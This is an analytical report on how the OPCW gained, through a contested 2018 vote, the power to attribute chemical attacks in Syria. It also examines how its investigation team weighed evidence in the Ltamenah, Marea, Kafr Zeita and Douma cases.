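Iran had threatened to retaliate if the board reported it, but it had much less cooperation to withdraw than in 2006. The sponsors said in September that inspectors had not been inside any declared nuclear facility since June. When the board met again in November, Grossi reported that the only inspections of the past quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the four sponsors accused Iran of "stonewalling" and again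 asked it to let the inspectors return.

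## How did the OPCW gain the power to name those responsible in Syria?

The Security Council was divided over chemical attacks in Syria long before Iran's second referral divided it. In late 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of an international team that had been identifying the attackers. The following June, the OPCW's members gave that task to the organization's secretariat through a decision of their Conference, where no state has a veto. Russia called the decision illegitimate, and opponents of the decision then objected to the budget for the secretariat's new team.

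### A mission that could not name anyone

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the Ghouta area around Damascus and killed hundreds of people. Within weeks, under threat of military intervention, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to have its stockpile destroyed. Reports of chemical attacks continued, and the government and the armed opposition blamed each other, as Talmon and Yadav (2021) recount in *Germany works to strengthen the international response to the use of chemical weapons in Syria*.

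Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, announced a Fact-Finding Mission on 29 April 2014. No article of the Convention provides for one. According to the OPCW, he relied on his general authority to uphold the treaty's object and purpose, and Syria accepted the mission. Its task was to establish "the facts surrounding allegations of the use of toxic chemicals, reportedly chlorine", according to the first summary of its work (OPCW, 2014).

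The mission's experts interview casualties, doctors and witnesses, study hospital records and the remains of munitions, and divide their samples among independent laboratories. Their 21 reports cover 74 alleged attacks. The experts concluded that chemical weapons were used, or probably used, in 20 of those attacks: chlorine in 14, sarin in three and mustard agent in three.

The mandate of the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission in Syria does not let it say who carried out a chemical attack. This made its findings easier to accept, since a government could agree that chlorine had been dropped on a village and still blame its enemies.

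### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

The Security Council was the first to set up a body to name those responsible. On 7 August 2015, with Russia's support, it unanimously adopted *Resolution 2235*, which established a Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) of the OPCW and the UN. The JIM was to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" the people, groups or governments behind chemical attacks, including organisers and sponsors. It could investigate only incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemicals were used, or were likely used, as weapons. Syria had to give its investigators access to the places, people and materials they had reasonable grounds to ask for. The mandate lasted one year, with the option for the Council to extend it.

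In its first year the JIM investigated nine cases and named a perpetrator in four, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Considers Fourth Report by Joint Investigative Mechanism*. The JIM found that Syrian government helicopters had dropped chlorine on Talmenes, Sarmin and Qmenas, and that the Islamic State group had used sulphur mustard at Marea. The Security Council renewed the mandate in late 2016. But Russia and China then vetoed a draft resolution by Western states and others to sanction those responsible.

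On 4 April 2017 an attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed around 100 people. Three days later, before any international investigators had reported, the United States fired cruise missiles at the Syrian air base from which it believed the attack had come. The Fact-Finding Mission established that the chemical was sarin, and the JIM investigated who was responsible. Its investigators considered eight scenarios, including one in which somebody had staged the attack to frame the government. They judged the town too dangerous to visit, so they relied on several thousand photographs, videos and documents, and on interviews with more than 30 witnesses.

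Edmond Mulet, the head of the JIM, told the Security Council that the evidence pointed to the Syrian government. Experts thought an aerial bomb had most likely made the crater, and Syrian aircraft had been close by. Chemical markers also linked the sarin to a precursor from Syria's original stockpile. Mulet admitted that his team could not establish the type of aircraft or show that it had taken off from the base the Americans had hit. The United Nations' *Government, 'Islamic State' Known to Have Used Gas in Syria* covers the debate.

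Syria's representative complained that the report used "likely" and "unlikely" 32 times. This is a poor objection, because grading their confidence makes investigators more trustworthy. Russia made a better objection, that the team had visited the air base without taking samples. Mulet replied that there was little chance of finding sarin on a site of about ten square kilometres without knowing where to look. He was probably right, but the decision left a gap that Russia could cite. Ethiopia raised the most telling doubts, because it had no ally to protect and wanted the JIM to continue. Its representative asked how the investigators could be so confident when they had acknowledged irregularities and discrepancies in their own report.

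According to *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria* (Becker-Jakob, 2019), the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism attributed four of its eleven cases to the Syrian government and two to Islamic State, and left the other five open.

### Three vetoes in four weeks

Russia had already vetoed a one-year renewal of the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) on 24 October 2017, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out. It had asked the Security Council to wait until 7 November so that members could read the report first. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* records the Russian ambassador's promise to accept "clear, incontrovertible evidence" of guilt. Britain answered that linking the JIM's survival to the contents of its report was itself political. Others worried about a repeat of 2016, when a late renewal stopped the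 JIM's work for months and experienced staff left.

Russia vetoed renewal of the investigators' mandate twice more after reading their report, so a reasonable wish to read it first does not explain these vetoes. On 16 November it blocked another proposed one-year extension, while a rival text that Russia favoured got only four votes, as Sanders-Zakre reports in *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. The next day it blocked a Japanese proposal to extend the work by 30 days to allow time for negotiation, which twelve of the fifteen members had supported, according to the Oman Observer's *Russia again vetoes bid to renew Syria chemical attacks probe* (2017). This last veto is hard to explain by a wish for more time or better methods.

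Becker-Jakob writes that Russia's preferred replacement would have given the Security Council a larger part in choosing the investigators and, once they had finished, in determining the perpetrators. The Council, where Russia had a veto, would then have decided whether Russia's ally was guilty. By November 2017 Russia was using its veto to prevent further findings, having used it early that year to prevent a consequence.

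### The move to the Conference

The supporters of attribution then turned to the OPCW. By then, a nerve agent had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, and a reported chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma had led to American, British and French air strikes. On 30 May 2018, eleven states, including Britain, asked for a special session of the Conference of the States Parties. China, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela objected in a joint statement, in which they questioned the eleven states' motives.

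Delegates from 152 countries met in The Hague on 26 and 27 June. They had to vote even on the agenda, which they adopted by 98 to 9, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). Britain had proposed a draft decision with 30 co-sponsors. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment, and none got more than 23 votes. Russia and China withdrew a rival draft in favour of one from Burundi, which Burundi withdrew after the British draft passed.

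The Conference adopted the British text by 82 votes to 24. The opponents included South Africa, the Philippines, Viet Nam and India, as well as Syria, Russia, China and Iran. India had also voted against all five amendments, so its opposition can't be explained by consistent support for Russia.

The result depended on which states counted as voting. The Conference's rules define members "present and voting" as those that vote yes or no. There were 106 such votes, so the British needed 71 for a two-thirds majority, and they got 82. Another 26 states abstained, according to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. If abstentions had counted, the threshold would have been 88 and the decision would have failed.

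In paragraph 10 of the decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), OPCW members instructed the secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. The staff may investigate past or future attacks in which the Fact-Finding Mission has found use or likely use, except those on which the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism had already reported. They must report regularly to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and share information with a UN body that prepares files for criminal trials. Outside Syria, the secretariat can help to identify perpetrators only if a state requests it for an attack on its own territory.

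Becker-Jakob points out that the instruction is ambiguous. The staff are to identify "perpetrators", which suggests people whom a court might try, but they are to do so by reporting information about the "origin" of the weapons, which is closer to ordinary disarmament work. The members left the Director-General to decide how to reconcile the two. His secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which reports directly to him.

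### The fight over money

The team could not start without staff and equipment, so the opponents could next try to block it through the 2019 budget, which included eight new posts for it. Russia put the cost of attribution at €4 million. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted on the budget, with 27 members in favour, 5 against and 8 abstaining, one vote short of the 28 needed to approve it. A Russian alternative received 6 votes in favour.

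The full Conference took up the matter in November. China and Russia proposed that the Executive Council convene a working group, open to all members, to review how the secretariat planned to carry out the June decision. This would have delayed the work and returned it to the body that had just failed to pass the budget. The Conference rejected the proposal by 82 votes to 30, with 31 abstentions. It then rejected three budget amendments from Iran and Russia and adopted the original budget.

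Creating a fund for the computer systems the team would need took another vote, and twenty-six states voted against it. Delegates had reason to care about security, because in April Dutch military intelligence had caught Russian officers near the OPCW's headquarters preparing to break into its networks, and had escorted them out of the country.

The table compares five votes on attribution and its funding. The last column gives yes votes as a share of all yes and no votes.

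| Date and organ | Proposal | For, against, abstaining | Result | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017, Security Council | Renew the JIM for a year | 11, 2, 2 | Vetoed | 85% |
| 17 November 2017, Security Council | Renew the JIM for 30 days | 12, 2, 1 | Vetoed | 86% |
| 27 June 2018, OPCW Conference | Let the secretariat attribute attacks | 82, 24, 26 | Adopted | 77% |
| October 2018, OPCW Executive Council | 2019 budget | 27, 5, 8 | Failed | 84% |
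| November 2018, OPCW Conference | 2019 budget | 99, 27, 18 | Adopted | 79% |

Attribution survived because its supporters found the one body where neither a permanent member nor a bloc of abstainers could stop them. It had not become more popular after 2017, as the two proposals that passed had the smallest shares of support.

### Could the Conference create this power by a vote?

Russia argued that 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision. That figure includes every country that abstained or stayed away, and the OPCW's legal adviser confirmed that the vote was valid, as Talmon and Yadav note. The more serious objection is that even a valid vote could not authorise this task. Orakhelashvili (2020), a lawyer at the University of Birmingham, sets out the case in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*. It runs roughly as follows:

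1. An international organisation has only the powers that states delegate to it by treaty. A correct vote cannot supply a missing power, as the International Court of Justice explained in a 1996 opinion on the World Health Organization.
2. An organ may take on a task the treaty doesn't mention only if the task is of the same general kind as those it does. The OPCW's task is verification, which concerns the weapons a state possesses. Attribution concerns what a state did in a particular conflict.
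3. Even if the OPCW as a whole could attribute attacks, the secretariat could not. Its role is to assist the other organs and to bring unresolved doubts about compliance to the Executive Council.
4. Attribution requires binding powers of access, which the Security Council has and the OPCW lacks.
5. The decision is therefore unlawful, and members need not cooperate with the team, accept its findings or pay for it.

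Defenders of this power rely on the broad wording of Article VIII. Under that article, the Conference oversees the Convention's implementation, acts to promote its object and purpose, reviews compliance, and may take decisions on any matter related to the Convention. Niels Annen, a German minister, told the special session that nothing in the Convention prevented the secretariat from identifying perpetrators. He said the staff would do technical work, the political organs would draw conclusions from it, and other institutions would hold the perpetrators accountable.

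The two sides can agree on the first premise. The second is the weakest, because Article I bans the use of chemical weapons as well as their possession, and the Conference can hardly review a state's compliance with that ban without asking whether the state broke it. The Convention also has a procedure for investigating alleged use. Under paragraph 26 of Part XI of its Verification Annex, which the June decision cites, inspectors must report anything they learn that might help to identify the origin of the weapons. The British draft reused this language. The paragraph shows that the treaty's drafters expected inspectors to collect some of the evidence needed for attribution. It doesn't settle the matter, because a weapon's origin doesn't always identify its user, since rebels can fire a shell they captured from an army, and because no state had invoked the procedure for Syria.

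Orakhelashvili's third premise is stronger. The Convention expressly requires the staff only to tell governments of an unresolved doubt, which is a much smaller act than naming a state as responsible for a war crime. He also calls the mandate a "blank cheque", because if the Conference came to think a finding was wrong, it would need a two-thirds majority to say so and might not get one.

However, Article VIII also has the secretariat carry out functions "delegated to it by the Conference". Orakhelashvili quotes the clause but treats the secretariat's powers as merely preparatory and advisory. He also concedes that the Conference might arguably set up its own arrangements for attribution. If it can, the delegation clause largely supports assigning that work to the secretariat. The secretariat must also report its findings to the Executive Council, so the decision did not exclude the Council.

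The fourth premise identifies a practical weakness more than a legal one. Unlike Russia, Orakhelashvili accepts that establishing responsibility is not enforcement and does not belong to the Security Council alone. Binding powers had helped the JIM's investigators visit Damascus and the air base but did not get them to Khan Shaykhun. The Security Council had based Syria's duty to cooperate with the JIM on a 2013 resolution that also obliged Syria to cooperate with the OPCW itself. Defenders of the OPCW's power to name those responsible can argue that this duty to the OPCW continued after the JIM ended, though in 2013 nobody had asked the OPCW to name culprits.

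On the text alone, the defenders have the better case. Russia argued that such a large new task needed a formal amendment, and Ecuador wanted any decision that might imply an amendment to be made by consensus. But under Article XV of the Convention, a single negative vote defeats an amendment, so requiring one would have let Syria block any investigation of its own conduct.

No court appears to have ruled on the dispute. Orakhelashvili cites only opinions about other organisations, and one of them partly undercuts his argument. In 1962 the International Court of Justice held that spending by the wrong organ of the UN could still bind the UN as a whole. He replies that the UN's main organs are equals, whereas the OPCW's secretariat is subordinate to its Conference. With the UN General Assembly's authorisation, either of the OPCW's political organs could request an advisory opinion from the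 court. In 2018 the opponents were far from a majority in either organ, and the supporters had little reason to risk their victory.

### The price in consensus

Becker-Jakob writes that the 2019 budget was the first in the OPCW's history to need a vote. Days after adopting it, the members failed to agree on a final document at their five-yearly review conference, which customarily works by consensus. Malaysia's ambassador called the attribution mandate a "rushed job". France read out a declaration on behalf of 57 states, and Russia presented another for 26. McLeish describes a third, quiet group that either had no strong view on attribution or saw no way to reconcile the two sides.

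The June decision was one of several causes of the failure. Members also disagreed about how to describe the JIM's findings, and the United States would not accept any mention of Palestine as a party to the Convention. Relations between Russia and the West had already broken down over Salisbury before the special session began. Despite the failure, inspectors continued their routine work of checking the destruction of old stockpiles, and the secretariat started to recruit the new team.

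Becker-Jakob thinks the contested vote did not reduce the team's technical ability but would affect how Russia and Syria received its results. The JIM's history suggests that the effect on Russia was small, because Russia had joined the unanimous vote that created the JIM and still rejected its findings once they implicated Russia's ally. The contested vote did give opponents a new argument, that the team had no right to produce its reports, which let them dismiss the findings without discussing the evidence. The dispute over the mandate may have mattered more to countries such as India, which had no part in the Syrian war and objected to the decision from the start.

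## How does the OPCW team establish who was responsible?

The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It has issued five reports since then, naming Syrian government forces as the attackers in four and the Islamic State group in one. For most of that time its members could not enter Syria, so they relied on interviews with witnesses and on material other people had collected there, mainly bomb fragments, soil samples and videos. They combine several kinds of evidence and look for the explanation that fits all of it.

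### Choosing the cases

According to the team's first report (OPCW, 2020), the team started with 39 attacks in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found use or likely use of chemical weapons. The mission itself counted 20, presumably because it grouped some attacks that the team counted separately. The team removed the six attacks that the JIM had already attributed and ranked the other 33, mainly by the number of casualties, the quantity and reliability of the existing evidence, and the type of chemical. It then published a provisional list of nine and began with three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in one week of March 2017.

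A small team could hardly have investigated all 33, but its criteria favour attacks that left witnesses and physical remains. Three attacks from April 2014 were on the list of nine, and none of the five reports covers them. The reports are therefore not a representative sample, and their four-to-one ratio does not show how often each side used chemical weapons.

### What "reasonable grounds to believe" requires

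The team names a person or group as a perpetrator only if it has enough reliable information for "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that they were involved. It took this standard from UN commissions of inquiry. The International Criminal Court uses a similar test to issue an arrest warrant but requires much stronger proof to convict. A finding can therefore meet the team's standard and still leave doubts that would matter at a trial.

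Sometimes the team claims more than its standard requires. It described its conclusions on Ltamenah as "the only ones that could reasonably be reached" from the evidence as a whole. But its standard, like the one a prosecutor must meet to get an arrest warrant, does not require ruling out every other reasonable explanation. The formal finding is more limited than the team's description of it, so a reasonable doubt about the stronger claim does not necessarily refute the finding.

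The team also sets limits on its own role. It is not a court, so it cannot summon witnesses, demand documents or declare anyone guilty of a crime. It also cannot make "final findings of non-compliance", which it leaves to the OPCW's political organs. In remarks on the third report published by the OPCW (2023), the team's coordinator likewise left the fight against impunity to the political organs and the courts. The team reads the word "perpetrators" in its mandate as covering anyone directly or indirectly involved, from an individual to a government. Officers' names are blacked out in the public reports, but member governments can read them in a confidential annex.

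These limits leave governments less room to dispute a violation than the IAEA's wording did. When ElBaradei reported "breaches" by Iran, a board member could accept every fact and still argue that the breaches did not amount to non-compliance. In its first report, the OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that "the Syrian Arab Republic used chemical weapons". A government that accepts this finding can hardly deny that Syria broke the Convention's ban on use, and can only argue about how to respond.

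### Evidence and rival explanations

For each attack the team examines six kinds of evidence:

- the military situation and the weather
- the munition and its impact
- the aircraft or other means of delivery
- the victims' symptoms
- the remnants found at the site
- the chemistry of the samples

Because outsiders collected most of the material, the team has to reconstruct its chain of custody, the record of who held each object and when. It checks where and when people filmed an object, compares the footage with the object itself, and interviews the people who picked it up. For the Ltamenah attack of 24 March, the team set aside a large piece of sheet metal because it could not fully confirm the object's history and specialists were unsure what it came from.

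The investigators also list rival explanations before they settle on one. For Ltamenah they considered four: somebody had brought chemical weapons to the site, dropped them from the air, launched them from the ground, or set off a conventional explosion and added chemicals later to frame the government. The Syrian government had argued that armed groups had an interest in fabricating attacks. Others alleged that the White Helmets, a rescue organisation in opposition areas, had helped stage them. The team also asked whether a rogue unit could have acted without orders.

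The team acknowledges that some of the evidence fits more than one explanation. The light wind and layer of cold air near the ground on the morning of 30 March would have suited either a sarin attack or a staged one. The crater was too small for a bomb full of explosives, but either a chemical bomb with a small bursting charge or a carefully measured charge on the ground could have made it. The team therefore had to rely on other evidence to tell these possibilities apart.

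### Ltamenah, 30 March 2017

At about six that morning, people in Ltamenah heard an aircraft and then several impacts, one of them quieter than the others. At least 60 people fell ill. Some lost consciousness, and medical staff saw the pinpoint pupils that nerve agents cause. The team heard of no deaths. Armed groups held the town. They had been advancing on the city of Hama, and government forces were driving them back.

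Metal fragments lay up to about 50 metres from the crater. Munitions specialists judged it "more than likely" that seven of them came from an M4000, a 350-kilogram bomb that Syria had designed and built to carry chemicals. They recognised a tail fin, two filling plugs and part of a mixing paddle. The paddle matters because an ordinary bomb doesn't need one. The M4000 carries the ingredients of sarin in two compartments, with methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF) in the front and isopropanol and hexamine in the rear. Before the crew loads the bomb onto an aircraft, the paddle pierces the membrane between the compartments and mixes the ingredients.

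Syria had told the OPCW that by November 2013 it had destroyed all its M4000s or used them as conventional bombs. It said it had converted and used 2,000 chemical bombs before joining the Convention, but the OPCW could not verify this. The specialists did not think the Ltamenah fragments came from a converted bomb, because one would have broken into smaller, sharper pieces and scattered them further.

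Specialists opened the two filling plugs and the piece of the paddle system to check whether someone could have put sarin on old bomb parts. The plugs were still sealed, and all three parts were difficult to open. Laboratories found chemicals inside the parts that matched Syria's method of making sarin. The paddle also contained the kind of grease it would need in order to turn. To fake this evidence, someone would have had to contaminate the inside of sealed parts without leaving signs of it.

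Laboratories also compared the sarin with DF from Syria's stockpile. One of them made sarin from two samples of this DF, and the chemicals it produced correlated strongly with those found at Ltamenah, and also correlated with those from the attack on nearby Khan Shaykhun five days later. The team knew of nobody else who had made sarin this way. The full chemical analysis is in a confidential annex that only member governments can read, so independent scientists cannot check the most important comparison in the case.

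The evidence about the aircraft is less direct. Spotters in opposition areas, who tracked military flights to warn people to take shelter, reported that an Su-22 ground-attack jet had left Shayrat, the airbase that the United States struck after the Khan Shaykhun attack. Other sources reported that an Su-22 took off from Shayrat at 05:36 and returned by 06:03. The base is about 95 kilometres from Ltamenah, so if those times are right, the bomb fell several minutes before 06:00. That roughly matches the approximate time the witnesses gave.

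The team worked out the military unit from the type of aircraft and the base. According to its sources, only the Syrian air force flew Su-22s in that part of the war, and both squadrons flying them from Shayrat belonged to the 50th Brigade of the 22nd Air Division. The team therefore named that brigade. It did not cite a pilot's testimony or a loading record connecting a particular aircraft to the bomb. It had information that Shayrat stored chemical weapons and that former members of Syria's chemical weapons programme were there in late March, but it did not publicly identify its sources for this.

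The investigators also examined how an armed group might have obtained contaminated M4000 parts. They found one range where Syria had tested bombs and warheads with sarin, in 2009 and earlier. Fighters had come close to the range, but the team could not confirm that they had ever captured it. The team also had information that Syria had tested the M4000 with sulphur mustard, not sarin. Theft from the stockpile was another possibility and might have been Syria's best defence, but Syria insisted that its chemical weapons had always been under its full control.

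The evidence is strongest on the bomb and the sarin, which both point to the Syrian state. The attribution to the 50th Brigade is reasonable but depends more on unnamed sources. The team could not establish who gave the order. It nevertheless stated that attacks of this kind happen only on orders from the highest levels of the Syrian armed forces, but it published little evidence for this general claim.

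Chlorine is harder to trace than sarin because it has many industrial uses. On 25 March 2017 a cylinder of chlorine came through the roof of Ltamenah's hospital, and a surgeon died after breathing the gas. The chemical analysis could not show where the chlorine came from. A medical expert could not conclude with high confidence from the patients' records alone that chlorine had caused their symptoms. The team relied instead on witnesses who had seen a helicopter, on the spotters' warnings, and on a comparison of the cylinder, which was about 38 centimetres wide, with the hole, which was at least 50 centimetres wide.

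### Five reports in six years

The team has issued the following reports:

| Place and date of attack | Agent | Party named | Report issued | Years from attack to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin (24 and 30 March), chlorine (25 March) | Syrian air force | 8 April 2020 | 3.0 |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces | 12 April 2021 | 3.2 |
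| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces | 27 January 2023 | 4.8 |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State | 22 February 2024 | 8.5 |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces | 21 January 2026 | 9.3 |

The Tiger Forces were an elite unit that fought for the government on several fronts and controlled air force helicopters. Douma was the deadliest attack on the list, with 43 dead, according to CNBC Africa's *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack*. The OPCW (2023) published that finding in the team's third report. The investigators considered and rejected Syria's claim that the attack was staged with the bodies of people killed elsewhere, according to the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw. Critics later used leaked documents to attack the OPCW's work on Douma.

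Much of each delay came before the team started. In November 2017, just as the JIM was ending, the Fact-Finding Mission published its finding on the 30 March attack in Ltamenah. The new team did not begin work until June 2019 and finished its first report ten months later. The mission did not report on the Marea and Kafr Zeita attacks until January 2022, more than five years after they took place. The team then spent just over a year on Marea and nearly two on Kafr Zeita.

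### The finding against Islamic State

On 1 September 2015, artillery shells leaking a black liquid that smelled of garlic hit the town of Marea in northern Syria. The team concluded that Islamic State had fired them and that the liquid was sulphur mustard, which causes severe burns and blisters (OPCW, 2024). This is some evidence against the charge that the team was biased against the Syrian government, because it used the same method and blamed a different party.

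Each method of making sulphur mustard leaves different impurities. The sample from Marea came from an improvised version of the Levinstein process, whereas Syria had used the Meyer process for its declared stockpile, as had Iraq's former weapons programme. The team therefore considered it extremely unlikely that Islamic State had captured the agent from either country's stockpile. It cleared the Syrian government of the attack and of having lost control of the chemical used in it.

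The shells had a range of no more than 15 kilometres, and Islamic State held the land for at least that distance to the north, south and east of the town. Syrian opposition groups and the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces were also within range, but the team had no credible information that either could make and fire sulphur mustard. The team also considered Jabhat al-Nusra, an Islamist group that Syria and Russia had accused of using toxic chemicals, but found that the group had already withdrawn from the area.

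The finding that Islamic State carried out the Marea attack disproves the crude version of the charge, that the team would blame the Syrian government whatever the evidence. The team had put this attack on its list in 2019, before it had published any findings, so it did not choose the case to answer criticism of them. But the case is a weak test of political independence, because no government was defending Islamic State. Syria had told the OPCW's Executive Council in November 2015 that the group had used chemical weapons in Marea. Naming an opposition group with Western support would have been a harder test, and none of the team's five reports has done so. This could simply reflect the evidence, since four of the five concern attacks from the air and the opposition had no aircraft.

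### Working without Syria's cooperation

Syria refused to recognise the June 2018 decision, the team or its mandate. When the secretariat proposed bringing the team's coordinator to talks in Damascus in May 2019, Syria said it would not issue a visa. In later letters, the secretariat asked for information about the origin of the weapons, access to sites and witnesses, and the results of any criminal investigation Syria had carried out. The team offered to meet Syrian officials wherever they liked. In December 2019 it sent Syria the four scenarios for Ltamenah and asked for any evidence that might support them, but received none.

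The team decided not to treat these refusals as evidence of guilt. This was fair to Syria, which objected to the mandate on legal grounds but may also have had a reason to hide something. It also meant that a government could refuse to cooperate without weakening its position in the team's findings. Before the Marea report, Syria sent a confidential reply that did not answer the team's questions. The team again did not count this against Syria, and cleared it.

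For Ltamenah, the team obtained information from 16 member states and interviewed 20 people. It also asked for help from human rights groups, archives of war videos and the White Helmets. Anyone who trusted the Syrian government more than these groups saw this as a weakness, because some of the groups had taken sides in the war or been accused of staging attacks. The team did not pay for their help and required assurances that nobody had put pressure on witnesses. Physical evidence was a better safeguard, because a biased rescuer could lie about a helicopter but would have found it much harder to put the right chemicals inside a sealed filling plug.

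### Kafr Zeita and the missing flight

The team was investigating a chlorine attack on the town of Kafr Zeita when President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. The new authorities promised full access. In February 2025 a member of the team entered Syria for the first time, and in September Syrian officials gave the team documents. This was the first time the country had cooperated with one of the team's investigations. The OPCW (2026) published the results the following January.

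The investigators still did not visit Kafr Zeita, citing logistical and security problems. Their experts also expected little new evidence there after nine years of damage and decay. But the OPCW had held the cylinder since April 2017, so the team could examine it directly. Its dents indicated that it had hit the ground at about 120 metres a second, far too fast for a fall from the sides of the valley where it landed. An expert ran more than 40,000 simulations of drops from aircraft and found the impact compatible with a helicopter flying higher than about 550 metres, or with a plane flying unusually low and slowly. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter.

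The cylinder also provided evidence against staging. Chlorine had stripped the zinc from its brass valve and left a red-brown colour that soon disappears under corrosion. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack show that colour, so the cylinder could not have come from an older attack. It was mounted in a metal frame with three fins, a design investigators had not seen before but which government forces later used repeatedly. The team argues that anyone staging the attack would have copied a known design, and would have been very unlikely to guess which one the government would adopt next.

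The new documents included flight records from Hama airbase, where the team believed the helicopter had taken off. They show no flight by a helicopter of the right type at the right time. Experts told the team that leaving a chemical mission out of the official records would be consistent with Syria's secrecy about such missions. This is plausible, but it means the team did not count the missing entry against its conclusion, though it would have counted a matching entry as confirmation. Checking the records for 25 March 2017 would be one way to test the explanation. According to the team, the helicopter that attacked Ltamenah's hospital that day also left from Hama. If that flight is missing too, the explanation becomes much stronger.

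The team had no flight record, so it relied on elimination. It considered 13 airbases within range and ruled out six that the opposition held, Aleppo's airport because it was too close to the front line, and two where satellite images showed no helicopters of the right type. Witnesses, including at least five spotters, pointed to Hama, one of the four that remained. Russia also flew helicopters of this type in Syria and shared control of the airspace over Kafr Zeita. The team attributed the attack to the Syrian air force partly because it had no information pointing to anyone else, a weaker basis than evidence that Russia had no helicopter there.

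The team added that the attack fitted a pattern, citing its first report among three cases in which helicopters operated by the Tiger Forces had dropped similar cylinders. This overstated the first report, in which the team had found too little corroboration to say whether the Tiger Forces were involved in the attack on Ltamenah's hospital. The mistake does not affect the evidence from the cylinder, but it makes the case against the Tiger Forces look somewhat more established than it was.

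Even with Syria's cooperation, the team could not establish who ordered the attack on Kafr Zeita, though it had information that the high command had by then given field commanders the authority to use chlorine.

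## How well founded were the attacks on the Douma findings?

The attribution team's 2023 report on Douma was part of a dispute that had begun inside the OPCW five years earlier. Two inspectors, Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan, believed that the secretariat had overstated the evidence for a chemical attack and excluded doubters from the final work. Russia, Syria and some Western academics took up their case. The attribution team answered most of the scientific objections, though it left gaps, and the OPCW never fully answered the complaints about procedure.

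### The attack, the air strikes and the first two reports

In April 2018, Douma was the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta, an area near Damascus. Talks on its surrender broke down on 6 April, and heavy air strikes resumed. The next evening, reports of a chemical attack spread, and videos showed dozens of bodies in an apartment block. A yellow gas cylinder lay on the block's roof terrace, its nozzle over a hole in the concrete. Another lay on a bed elsewhere in the town, in a top-floor apartment with a hole in its roof. The following morning, Jaysh al-Islam, the armed group that held Douma, agreed to surrender. Syria denied the attack and accused the group of fabricating it.

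The United States, Britain and France responded early on 14 April by bombing a research centre near Damascus and a military site near Homs. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission entered Syria that day but first reached Douma a week later, after gunmen had attacked a security team checking the first two sites on its list. Before any inspector had seen the town, therefore, three powerful member states had staked their credibility on the claim that a chemical attack had taken place there.

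The mission issued an interim report on 6 July (reproduced in UN Security Council, 2018). Laboratories had found no nerve agent, but they had found "various chlorinated organic chemicals" whose significance the mission was still studying. The mission had not yet worked out how the cylinders had arrived.

The OPCW's fact-finding mission was firmer in March 2019. Its *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019) found reasonable grounds to conclude that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that the chemical was "likely molecular chlorine", or chlorine gas. The report called it "possible" that the gas had come from the cylinders. The mission could not name a culprit, but its outside experts thought a cylinder striking from above had made the hole in the terrace, and the rebels had no aircraft.

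### How the cylinders arrived

Henderson, an engineer, had written an "Engineering Assessment" of the cylinders, which leaked in May 2019. He thought there was a "higher probability" that someone had placed both by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. He had three main reasons:

1. In his simulations, a cylinder falling from 500 metres or more broke right through the terrace, but the real one had stopped in the hole. Somebody had probably put it in an existing crater.
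2. The hole above the bedroom was too small for the cylinder to pass through with its valve intact.
3. He could find no way for the cylinder to have bounced from the floor onto the bed.

Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, replied that the assessment strayed into attribution, so he had Henderson send it to the new attribution team. This was a weak reason for leaving it out of the mission's report. The mission had published its own experts' view of how the cylinders caused the damage, and that view pointed towards a culprit just as much as Henderson's did.

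The OPCW's attribution team took the assessment more seriously. In its 2023 report, the team objected that Henderson had given no reason for his minimum drop height of 500 metres. Its experts could reproduce the terrace damage with a fall of about 175 metres, or a longer one if the cylinder had hit a wall first. Henderson's simulations therefore showed at most that the helicopter had flown lower than he assumed.

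That answer works only if a helicopter would have flown so low over a rebel town. Russia maintained that Syrian helicopters stayed above 2,000 metres over settlements to avoid ground fire, and the attribution team had itself suggested in 2020 that flying at about 4,000 metres would reduce the danger in daylight. The team's explanation for the bedroom cylinder in Douma required a drop from between about 140 and 1,000 metres. The team replied that the attack took place after sunset and that the rebels no longer used a missile system they had captured. This reply is reasonable, but the team inferred the height from the damage. It had asked Syria and Russia for official flight data and received none.

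The team's reply on the size of the hole is better. The hole was 166 centimetres long. The cylinder and its metal frame measured about 167.5 centimetres before impact, but the impact bent the frame's fins and tore its tail, shortening the assembly to roughly 150 centimetres. Whether the cylinder bounced onto the bed is harder to settle. The team's expert described a path in which it turned as it came through the roof, hit the floor slowly and rebounded onto the bed, which the team called "conceivable". This refutes Henderson's claim that no such path existed, but it does not show that the cylinder took it.

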